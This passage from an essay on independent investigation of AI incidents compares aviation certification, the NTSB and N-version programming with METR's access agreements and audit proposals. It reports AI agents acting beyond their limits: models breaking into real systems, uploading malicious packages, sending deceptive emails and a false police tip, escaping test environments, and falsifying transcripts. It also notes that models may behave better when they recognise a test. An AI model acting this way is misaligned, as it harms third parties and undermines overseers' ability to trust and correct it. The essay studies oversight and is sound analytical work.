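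The rule also needs enforcing. In another audit, carried by the space news site SpaceRef, the inspectors asked NASA's chief engineer to make sure that projects complied with the policy on independent checking, and NASA agreed with the intent. The National Academies had warned that tight deadlines and budgets can lead managers to cut back these checks when they should expand them.

NASA's software handbook says that problems with the Shuttle and the International Space Station were found well into operations, although the agency's best engineers had worked on both. It uses this to argue for outside checkers with new tools. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't show how many of those problems independent checkers would have found earlier.

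### What the checkers could not compel

The Space Shuttle could fly with known software errors. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) describes waivers, by which the Shuttle programme accepted a known error as a tolerable risk and might fix it later, when it had time and money. A separate class covered errors that could threaten lives but that, in the programme's view, established procedures or the Shuttle's physical limits would prevent from causing harm.

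Waivers can be reasonable, because a late correction can introduce a worse error, and checkers who could stop a flight over any defect would in effect be running the programme. A waiver also shows that the programme knew about the error and chose to fly. But if the waiver relies on a procedure, someone needs to test whether people will follow it in an emergency. An assumption that people would respond this way contributed to two airliner crashes.

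### MCAS and the two crashes

Boeing's 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which affected its stability in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It could push the aircraft's nose down without any command from the pilots by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a control surface at the tail. MCAS used only one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air.

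The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes two crashes that followed wrong readings from that sensor. On 29 October 2018, MCAS pushed the nose of a Lion Air flight down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. On 10 March 2019, it activated four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight that crashed six minutes after take-off. The crashes killed all 346 people on board the two aircraft.

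Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and correct a false MCAS activation, but the same faulty sensor also set off a confusing number of other warnings. Comparing the two sensors could not have shown which reading was right, but a large difference would have been a good reason for MCAS to stop pushing the nose down.

### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

The FAA has to certify an aircraft before airlines can carry passengers in it, but it delegates much of the work. Under its Organization Designation Authorization programme, some employees paid by the manufacturer approve documents and decide on the FAA's behalf whether a design complies with the rules.

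Much of what outsiders know about how delegated certification worked for the MAX comes from the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The FAA set up this panel after the second crash, with members from NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The Boeing organisation that did the delegated work had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that supervised it had 45, including 24 engineers. That office had two technical staff for each of Boeing's five aircraft programmes, and some were new to the work.

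The FAA initially let Boeing's organisation accept about 40% of the MAX's certification plans, and delegated more as the project went on. It kept responsibility for the safety documents related to MCAS at first, but later delegated those too.

MCAS changed during certification, but the analysis of its safety did not keep up:

| Version of the software requirements | What changed | Safety analysis |
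|---|---|---|
| Revision C | MCAS acts only at high speed | Boeing analysed this version |
| Revision D | Boeing adds low speeds during flight tests | The panel found none |
| Revision E | The version the FAA certified | The panel found none |

Boeing considered high speed the critical case, so it saw no need to update the analysis. Its engineers also didn't regard MCAS as new, because a military tanker already used a version of it. This resembles testing one AI model and serving another, except that everyone could have known the software had changed. If anyone had been responsible for comparing version numbers, they would have seen that the analysis was out of date.

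The FAA was poorly placed to notice because Boeing's documents spread the description of MCAS over several files, many of them revisions of papers for the previous 737, and did not make clear its inputs or the limits of its authority. During certification, information on MCAS was also removed from the draft pilot manual. As a result, the FAA board that decided how much training pilots needed was not fully aware of the system.

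### Pressure on the delegated engineers

The panel reported signs of "undue pressure" on the Boeing engineers who acted for the FAA. The FAA's own office had interviewed these engineers, made a finding about the pressure and required corrective action. Insurance Journal (2019) listed the pressure and the shortage of FAA specialists among the panel's main conclusions.

The engineers' reporting lines made the problem worse. An engineer with a doubt had to try to settle it inside Boeing's organisation first. Boeing let engineers contact the FAA directly only about technical questions on how to show compliance, and they then had to summarise the conversation for Boeing's organisation. An engineer worried about a manager's reaction would have had good reason not to call the FAA. The engineers therefore lacked managerial independence, in addition to having no financial independence.

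The panel didn't show that pressure changed a particular decision about MCAS. It had only two weeks for the certification documents that Boeing held, and its members didn't have to agree on their recommendations. But the FAA had commissioned the review and was one of its main targets, so the panel had little reason to exaggerate the FAA's failings. The FAA members of the panel had not worked on certifying the MAX.

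The House committee went further in 2020, after receiving about 600,000 pages of records and conducting two dozen official interviews. It called the FAA's oversight "grossly insufficient" and blamed regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* notes that Republicans on the committee called it "partisan". The claim of capture is therefore more disputable than the finding, shared by both reviews, that the FAA did not supervise Boeing closely enough.

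### The case for delegation

The panel did not recommend abolishing delegation. It said that most aviation authorities delegate because this gives them a pool of expertise, and that the extent of delegation doesn't in itself make aircraft less safe if the authority stays involved. The workload would also make it very hard for the FAA to stop delegating. To replace Boeing's 1,500 people with its own, the FAA would have had to expand the supervising office to more than 30 times its size, and many of the suitable recruits would probably have come from Boeing.

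A regulator can delegate safely only if it knows which parts of the work to keep, and it needs some information from outside the applicant to decide. The FAA delegated review of the MCAS documents without knowing how much MCAS had changed. The panel believes that the FAA's involvement would probably have led to a safer design. It couldn't determine how Boeing and the FAA chose what to show the FAA's specialists. Other authorities have published criteria for this choice, such as how critical or new a system is.

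The panel also found that the same teams at Boeing designed each system and assessed its safety. It recommended that manufacturers have a separate safety group with the authority to influence the design. The group would still depend on the manufacturer for money, but its members would not be judging their own work.

The FAA (2022) lists the single sensor, the repeated commands and the authority of MCAS to move the stabiliser among the safety issues it had to settle in returning the redesigned aircraft to service. Under a change Congress made to the certification law at the end of 2020, the FAA must approve the individual engineers whom a maker of large airliners chooses to act on the FAA's behalf, and a supervisor who interferes with their work can be fined. The FAA also took over from Boeing the task of issuing the final certificate for each new MAX, and later handed part of it back. These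 changes give the engineers more protection from their managers, but Boeing still pays them.

### Why accident investigators are separate

When an airliner crashes in the United States, the manufacturer may have designed it badly and the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), may have been wrong to approve it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency independent of both, therefore investigates civil aviation accidents. Congress funds the NTSB directly, so its investigators can criticise the FAA without depending on it for their budget.

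The NTSB can demand documents and testimony. It takes custody of the wreckage and flight recorders, and controls who tests them. Custody is useful because others with an interest in the result may reach the evidence first. The House report describes two examples from the MAX crashes. A Lion Air mechanic supplied photographs that supposedly showed the faulty sensor's installation, but investigators found that they showed a different aircraft. A whistleblower alleged that Ethiopian Airlines staff opened the aircraft's maintenance records the day after the crash, although the rules required the airline to seal them at once. Nobody has established whether anyone altered the records.

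A pilot can write an honest log entry and still leave out the important fact. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft and had the same problem. A third pilot in the cockpit told them to cut the electrical power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. In the maintenance log, the captain reported several warnings but not that the crew had cut the power, so the next crew did not learn what had worked. A flight recorder stores an aircraft's movements regardless of what the pilot chooses to report.

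Investigators still need the manufacturer's help, because hardly anyone else understands its systems well enough. The NTSB's party system lets the manufacturer, the airline and others contribute technical staff, who work under the NTSB's lead investigator. Lawyers and insurers may not take part. The parties can suggest conclusions, but the NTSB writes its own.

The parties do have an interest in the outcome. As at the Saudi refinery in June 2017, a manufacturer's specialists may look first for the faults they already know, and the investigators may not know enough to object. But the NTSB decides what to examine, can hire other experts, and publishes its report whether or not the manufacturer agrees with it. Critics of the Hugging Face investigation want AI investigators to have similar freedom.

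The NTSB can't order anyone to change an aircraft. It sends recommendations to the FAA, which has to reply but may refuse them. In September 2019 it recommended better flight testing of systems like MCAS, Insurance Journal reports. It also has no power over evidence outside the United States. The MAX crashes happened in Indonesia and Ethiopia, so those countries led the investigations and the NTSB could only assist.

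### Twenty-seven programs with some of the same faults

If no single checker is fully independent, it seems sensible to use several. Engineers have applied this idea to software since the 1970s in a method called N-version programming. Separate teams write a program to the same specification, all the versions run at once, and the system acts on the majority answer. The calculated benefits depend on the versions failing independently.

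Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs without discussing the work with one another. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After passing 200 acceptance tests, each program ran on one million random inputs, and the researchers compared its results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

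Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst succeeded on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, at the rates Knight and Leveson measured, this would have happened on only about 127. At least three programs failed together on 704 inputs, while independent failures would have produced an average of less than one such input.

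Programs written in different places still failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on every one of them too. If the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

Some of the programmers had made the same mistake. A program can test whether three points lie on a straight line by calculating the angle they form at one of the points. The angle is zero if the other two points are on the same side and 180 degrees if they are on opposite sides, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically correct but can give the wrong answer because computers have limited precision. Knight and Leveson think the harder parts of a problem lead different people to make similar mistakes.

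Voting still helped. The figures below combine Knight and Leveson's measured averages with the result that unrelated failures would give:

| Arrangement | Failures per million inputs |
|---|---|
| One program, on average | about 700 |
| Majority of three programs, as measured | about 40 |
| Majority of three programs, if failures were unrelated | about 1 |

Adding two more programs reduced failures by a factor of about 17, but the factor would have been several hundred if the programs had failed independently. An organisation that uses three checkers can expect them to do better than one, but multiplying their error rates would badly underestimate how often they fail together.

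### The replies

The experiment annoyed supporters of N-version programming, especially Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and some of his former students. Knight and Leveson quote and answer their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics said that the students who wrote the programs had followed a casual process, that the programs were short and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. They predicted that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults.

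The critics pointed to their own experiment at UCLA, which produced six programs in six languages. They found one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before accepting the programs, and another pair among the five faults that later tests uncovered. Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults doesn't test whether programs fail independently, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They added that the UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

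Knight and Leveson make the stronger case in this exchange, although the account of it is their own. Their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that published failure rates. They also cite a later NASA experiment that one of the critics helped to run, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. It used 20 programs from four universities, and they say it reached the same conclusion.

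Another objection is more relevant to checking integrity. One critic argued that a group of programs gives a wrong answer only if most of them make similar errors, since otherwise they disagree and nobody is misled. Knight and Leveson reply that a system has also failed if it produces no answer. That is true of a missile defence system, but an investigator can accept disagreement between two checkers because it gives a reason to look further.

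Comparing two checkers can reveal that both are wrong only if they report more than a verdict. Whether a system is compromised is a yes-or-no question, so two checkers that are both wrong must give the same answer. If each one also lists the files it found altered or the requests it found suspicious, the lists may differ even though the verdicts agree. An investigator should therefore compare the detailed findings.

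Some engineers use separate programs to detect errors rather than to outvote them. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, where two programs controlled the flaps and slats, and the system disconnected if their results differed too much for too long. The crew could still land safely after a disconnection. On a Swedish railway, the signals turned red when two programs disagreed. Both designs need a safe state to fall back on, and neither detects an error that the two programs share.

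### Choosing checkers that differ

Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) analysed the faults in the 27 programs and concluded that small differences in the development environment would not greatly reduce correlated failures. Knight and Leveson had already suggested that software engineers copy hardware designers, who look for possible common-mode failures and then change the design to prevent them. For AI integrity, this would mean listing what two checkers have in common, such as training data, software or a source of evidence, and then replacing one of the checkers where the overlap is greatest.

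It is hard to show that the remaining overlap between checkers is harmless. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't establish independence at the very low failure rates life-critical systems need, because failures that rare would take too long to observe. An organisation that needs such a low rate therefore has to accept some uncertainty about its checkers, however many it adds.

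AI has made extra versions of a program much cheaper to write. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post on software engineering, reports that people have begun using language models to write many programs from one specification. But if the same model writes them all, the programs may be more alike than the students' were. Even models from different developers may have learned the same mistakes from the same public code.

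## Outside investigators inside AI companies

The NTSB can take custody of an aircraft's wreckage whether or not the manufacturer agrees. Outsiders who have investigated AI companies have mostly been invited in, and have had to negotiate with the company over what they could see and publish. METR, which helped to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, has worked under several such agreements, whose terms differ a lot.

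### Finding out why an agent misbehaved

An investigator who knows what an agent did may still not know why. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls investigating the reason "model forensics" and argues that a harmful action doesn't by itself show that a model has harmful goals. When researchers have looked closely at alarming behaviour, they have mostly found benign explanations. For example, an agent that breaks into a real server may have learned in training to win at any cost, and would then need retraining. But if it thought the server was part of the exercise, it may only need a better test.

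The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a procedure that METR proposed in July 2026. Companies would log every incident in which an agent acted against its developers' or users' intentions, and investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly. Two months earlier, METR had documented 44 incidents in a risk report on four large developers, including escapes from test environments, invented results and attempts to hide what the agents had done.

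METR wants to know which models took part in the incident, which safeguards were on, how the agents' reasoning changed, and whether they deceived people or colluded. It also wants to know whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. Its remaining questions are whether particular rounds of reinforcement learning rewarded the behaviour, whether the behaviour appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fix would remove the cause.

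Transcripts alone can't answer all of this, so METR asks for much more access:

| Access | What it could help to establish |
|---|---|
| Complete transcripts, or the environments the agents worked in | What the agents did and in what order |
| Interviews with staff | What the agents were supposed to do |
| Permission to run every model involved | Whether the behaviour recurs in similar situations |
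| Automated searches of the training data | How often similar behaviour occurred in training |
| Retraining without part of the data | Whether that part caused the behaviour |

In an ablation, researchers retrain the model without a set of its training tasks. If the behaviour they are investigating disappears, those tasks probably contributed to it. If it persists, the model may have learned it from other tasks. Each ablation requires another training run, which may be why METR treats ablations as useful but not essential.

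METR's experiments can still mislead if the model recognises a reconstruction as a test and behaves better than it otherwise would.

METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could supply basic facts sooner. Its investigation at OpenAI the following month was narrow and did not cover the causes in training.

### The incidents at Anthropic and the firm that ran the tests

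On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing its old tests after it learned of the Hugging Face break-in, according to the news site MeriTalk.

Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, the outside firm that had run the tests. Machines running Claude were connected to the internet, although the models' instructions stated that they were not. The models got into real systems by simple means, such as exploiting weak passwords. In one case a model uploaded a malicious package to the Python Package Index, a public library of software, and 15 real systems ran it.

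The same fault affected Irregular's work for OpenAI and Meta. One of OpenAI's models reached the internet and compromised a website that shared its name with the target in Irregular's exercise. Irregular told Martin that the incidents at the three companies came from "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". This is a common-mode failure across an industry, because three competitors with separate staff had hired the same tester and one fault in its setup affected them all.

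Irregular declined to say whether other clients had the same problem, citing its continuing investigation. Its clients could search their own logs, as Anthropic had done, but in early August the public depended on Irregular, the firm responsible for the fault, to say how widespread it was.

Martin also reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute ran an evaluation with internet access in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented online personas, planted malicious code in a real software project and sent deceptive emails to the project's developers.

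The misconfiguration explains how Claude could reach real systems, but not fully why it attacked them. Irregular stressed that the incidents involved no "sophisticated cyber action", while Anthropic said its model went to "extensive lengths" in the attack on the package library. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, includes a critic's complaint that Anthropic told Congress the best explanation was the misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, and later backed away from that claim.

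METR's proposed experiments could help settle the matter. Researchers could run the same models in a sealed copy of the test, add increasingly clear signs that the target is real, and see whether the models stop. A model that stops once the signs are clear was probably confused, while one that carries on has a more serious problem.

METR was investigating the Anthropic incidents by early October, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. It doesn't appear to have published the results by early November. METR's *Featured Research*, a list of its assessments with entries up to 22 September, has no report on the incidents. METR published a report on Anthropic on 5 November, but this was separate from its investigation of the hacking incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

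Meanwhile, Anthropic disclosed more cases. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that one Claude model sent the police a false tip about a murder and Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. Anthropic considers these cases less serious than the earlier ones. Not all of them involved breaking into systems, so an investigation of the July disclosures alone could miss a wider tendency of the models to act on real systems without permission.

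### What METR could see and what it could publish

METR's recent agreements gave it very different combinations of access and freedom:

| Subject | What METR could examine | What the company could remove | What it removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in, at OpenAI (August 2026) | About 1,300 transcripts and some staff, but not the main model | Any non-public information | Nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it |
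| One section of an Anthropic risk report (October 2026) | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Any part of the review, or all of it | Nothing |
| Anthropic's pace of research (November 2026) | Internal data on training and unreleased models, and staff | Any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most useful |

The October review had the strictest terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto publication. It didn't, and after its comments they made only minor changes, which didn't alter any conclusions. They describe the review as "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from Anthropic's own report. Reviewers who see only a company's report can find gaps in its argument but can't check whether its evidence is accurate or complete.

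A veto can mislead readers even if the company never edits a review. Suppose a company commissions ten reviews, four of which turn out critical, and vetoes three of those. Readers then see seven reviews, six of them favourable, so the share of favourable reviews rises from 60% to 86%. The reviewers can still truthfully write in each published review that the company changed nothing. To prevent this, the company could announce every review when it begins, so that outsiders notice if one never appears.

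There is no sign that Anthropic has used a veto this way, and METR has published criticism of the company. In May, METR (2026) wrote that it did not think an earlier Anthropic risk report "adequately supports its conclusion", partly because a staff survey Anthropic cited as evidence was too weak.

For the November report, METR's staff had far deeper access between 12 August and 29 October. They saw data on training and computing power, test results for unreleased models, and Anthropic's own forecasts. They also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that the public version "overall understates" how much the company's work was speeding up, which nobody could have established from that version alone.

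Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions. METR concedes that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than it should.

The agreement limited the damage from redactions by letting METR publish its overall conclusions about risk freely and disclose whether they depended on material that Anthropic had removed. METR also included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, according to its redaction statement, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Readers can at least see where the gaps are, although METR adds that it could hardly describe some redactions without revealing what they covered.

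Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive, and that publishing exactly what was speeding up Anthropic's research could help others go faster and so increase the risks that worried METR.

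The argument about risk is reasonable, since METR was studying whether AI development might accelerate dangerously. The commercial argument deserves more suspicion, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month and had an obvious interest in what investors read. Both arguments would also apply to an incident investigation. If an agent misbehaves because of how the company trained it, the evidence will mostly be training details, which a company most wants to keep from competitors.

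*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that auditors publish a shortened version of their report and give the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, to a regulator. A regulator with the full text could judge whether the redactions were justified, which outside readers of METR's November report can't do.

### Embedded evaluators and Accenture's other business

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access much like an employee's. They could watch a model's training, talk to the people responsible, and notice problems that a test of the finished model would miss.

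CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that on 15 October Anthropic announced terms giving six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They can publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can remove only limited categories of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture.

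These terms are much better than those METR had agreed to earlier for the October review. The exception for privileged material could still be large after an incident, because companies often have their lawyers direct the internal investigation and may then claim privilege over much of what it produces. METR could ask Anthropic to agree in advance that privilege won't cover logs, transcripts or other records that exist regardless of any legal advice.

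Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business Faculty leads the work. Anthropic pays Accenture directly. Tom's Guide reports that the two companies also run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

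The joint business is a bigger problem than the fee. A contract can protect the fee, for instance by having Anthropic pay in advance regardless of what the evaluators find. Accenture's future sales are much harder to protect if a damaging report harms Anthropic's reputation or the partnership. Even if nobody at Faculty falsifies anything, an evaluator worried about the wider relationship might stop looking sooner.

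In Accenture's favour, a large firm can supply more people than a small non-profit, and companies in other industries routinely pay their own auditors. Anthropic acknowledges that the standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding are not yet settled, and says it is discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money. METR is already funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, but it accepts free model access and computing credits from the companies it assesses, so it isn't fully financially independent of them either.

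*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes requiring auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and requiring people who move between an AI company and an auditor to wait before starting the new job. It also proposes standard contracts, which would stop companies from shopping around for the most lenient auditor. These measures would not rule out Accenture, but they would make its commercial ties easier to judge.

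### The investigator as a target

An organisation that holds several companies' secrets is attractive to attackers. METR (2026) describes two security incidents of its own. In one, in March 2026, a METR researcher ran AI agents on a personal cloud server that was reachable from the internet. A flaw in the application silently switched off its login check. An attacker found the server and asked one of the agents for the key it used to access a model. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to spend about $600,000 in computing credits that the model's developer had given METR.

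METR took so long to notice the theft because its normal work produces heavy use and strange error messages. These hid the theft, much as frequent breakages could hide sabotage at Natanz. The credits were also free, so METR received no bill that could have alerted it, and nobody could set a spending limit on the key.

In May, attackers systematically probed METR's public systems, possibly in search of access to unreleased models. At the time, a tool for viewing transcripts had a bug that could expose unpublished data, and someone had accidentally put sensitive model outputs into the tool's database. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug. METR believes the attackers never exploited it.

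METR's assurance that nobody saw sensitive data is partly a self-assessment. However, METR investigated with its security consultants, and one of them, Calif, checked its findings on the first incident. The researcher in the March incident had no access to confidential data, which shows the value of METR's internal barriers.

If an investigator's systems are insecure, an intruder could alter the evidence as well as steal it. Giving METR's embedded staff Anthropic hardware reduces this risk, because the company's secrets don't have to leave its network. But it puts the investigators' computers inside the network they are investigating. After a break-in at Anthropic, or an incident in which its AI agents had taken over internal machines, METR's staff would need at least some equipment that the compromise couldn't have reached, and a way to copy evidence onto it.

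### Four levels of assurance

A reader of an audit needs to know how much the auditors took on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose:

| Level | What an outsider can conclude | Present status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A particular system has certain properties, if the company's information is accurate | The best of current practice, proposed as a baseline |
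| AAL-2 | The company as a whole handles its risks in a certain way, with less reliance on its own statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | The same kind of conclusion, resting on fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The company hasn't deceived the auditors about anything important | Not yet feasible |

The levels describe the strength of the evidence, not how safe the company is. An AAL-2 audit of one company could find worse safeguards than an AAL-1 audit of another.

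METR's October review of a single company document is near the bottom of this scale. METR's embedded staff might reach AAL-2, since they can compare Anthropic's written statements with its system records. They still couldn't rule out deliberate deception, because Anthropic runs the systems that they get the evidence from.

The proposal also recommends extra reviews after serious incidents and a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees financial auditors in the United States. Some of the people behind the proposal work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in more auditing. That doesn't make the levels less useful for comparing audits.

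The levels mainly describe how far auditors rely on the company. After a compromise, however, an honest company can pass on records that its own agents have falsified, as some of the Hugging Face transcripts show. An auditor could be right to trust everyone at the company and still reach the wrong conclusion. At any level, the auditor also has to ask which records the agents could have changed.

### What to record before an incident

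Investigators can examine only what somebody has kept. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that an incident with an agent unfolds over many steps, so a single request and its answer explain little. They propose recording the whole sequence, including messages, connected systems and the tools' versions. For security incidents they add some items that earlier proposals left out:

- what the agent read from its memory and wrote to it, which can reveal a planted note
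- which agent delegated work to which, and how far each trusted the others, which can help to trace where an attack came in
- how agents communicated with each other, which can reveal behaviour that no single agent would show

The message board in the OpenAI incident shows why the last item is necessary, because someone reading only one transcript would have seen only a small part of what the group did.

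Collecting these records also creates problems. Agents may run in parallel on machines whose clocks differ, so investigators may not be able to tell which of two events came first. Detailed records can also contain personal data and trade secrets. Pustozerova and colleagues add that nobody has settled what incident reports are for. A report that lets engineers reproduce a failure needs different contents from one that must withstand legal scrutiny in court.

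*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) borrows from the study of human error in safety-critical industries, which traces a chain of causes from an organisation's practices to one person's mistake. For an agent, the chain can include its training and design, the conditions it encountered while working, and errors in its reasoning. Applied to the Anthropic incidents, this approach would count both the misconfigured network and the model's decision to attack as causes.

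*AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a system for reporting incidents quickly. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a "national security case" explaining why the model is acceptably safe. Any event that weakened a claim in that case would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours. This definition would cover near misses. For example, an agent that escapes from its test environment without doing any damage still weakens the claim that the environment can contain it.

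A reporting rule has to come with monitoring that can detect incidents, because a short deadline doesn't help until the developer knows that its own models are responsible. OpenAI didn't know its models were responsible for the Hugging Face attack until a week after it happened.

### Voluntary promises and legal duties

At the end of September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other large AI companies signed an accord at the White House committing to independent external auditors. The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it may be embarrassed, but outside investigators can't use it to compel the company to give them access.

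On 30 July a coalition of AI policy and safety groups wrote to the Trump administration to call for an independent investigation, with outside auditors, of the Hugging Face break-in. Tom's Guide reports that the Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide investigation. The commission can compel companies to produce documents, but researchers such as METR have no such power.

After Anthropic's later disclosures, the administration also told AI companies to notify victims and deal with incidents involving their models. The Insider calls this an appeal in one place and an obligation in another, so its legal force is unclear. State law may not fill the gap for long, because the critic quoted by thezvi says a draft bill Anthropic shared with Congress would override significant parts of it.

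The European Union has gone further in making incident reports a legal duty. Its AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks must report theirs to the EU's AI Office, and a code of practice sets out how. But Pustozerova and colleagues note that the EU has postponed the detailed requirements for high-risk systems, including the rules on keeping logs, to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

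Even when they apply, the logging rules don't specifically require a company to record tool calls, changes to an agent's memory or the delegation of work between agents. A company could comply and still lack the records an investigator needs most. The duties to report incidents and keep logs also don't give an outside organisation such as METR a right to examine the company.

A right of access would be of little use without a duty to preserve evidence. The EU's code of practice recognises that nobody can reconstruct an incident entirely afterwards. Even a legal right to enter OpenAI's building couldn't have given the investigators the missing copy of the message board from 13 July. A law could require companies to freeze logs, transcripts and copies of the models involved as soon as they suspect an incident, and to store their hashes with someone outside the company. Investigators could then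 negotiate access without losing evidence in the meantime.
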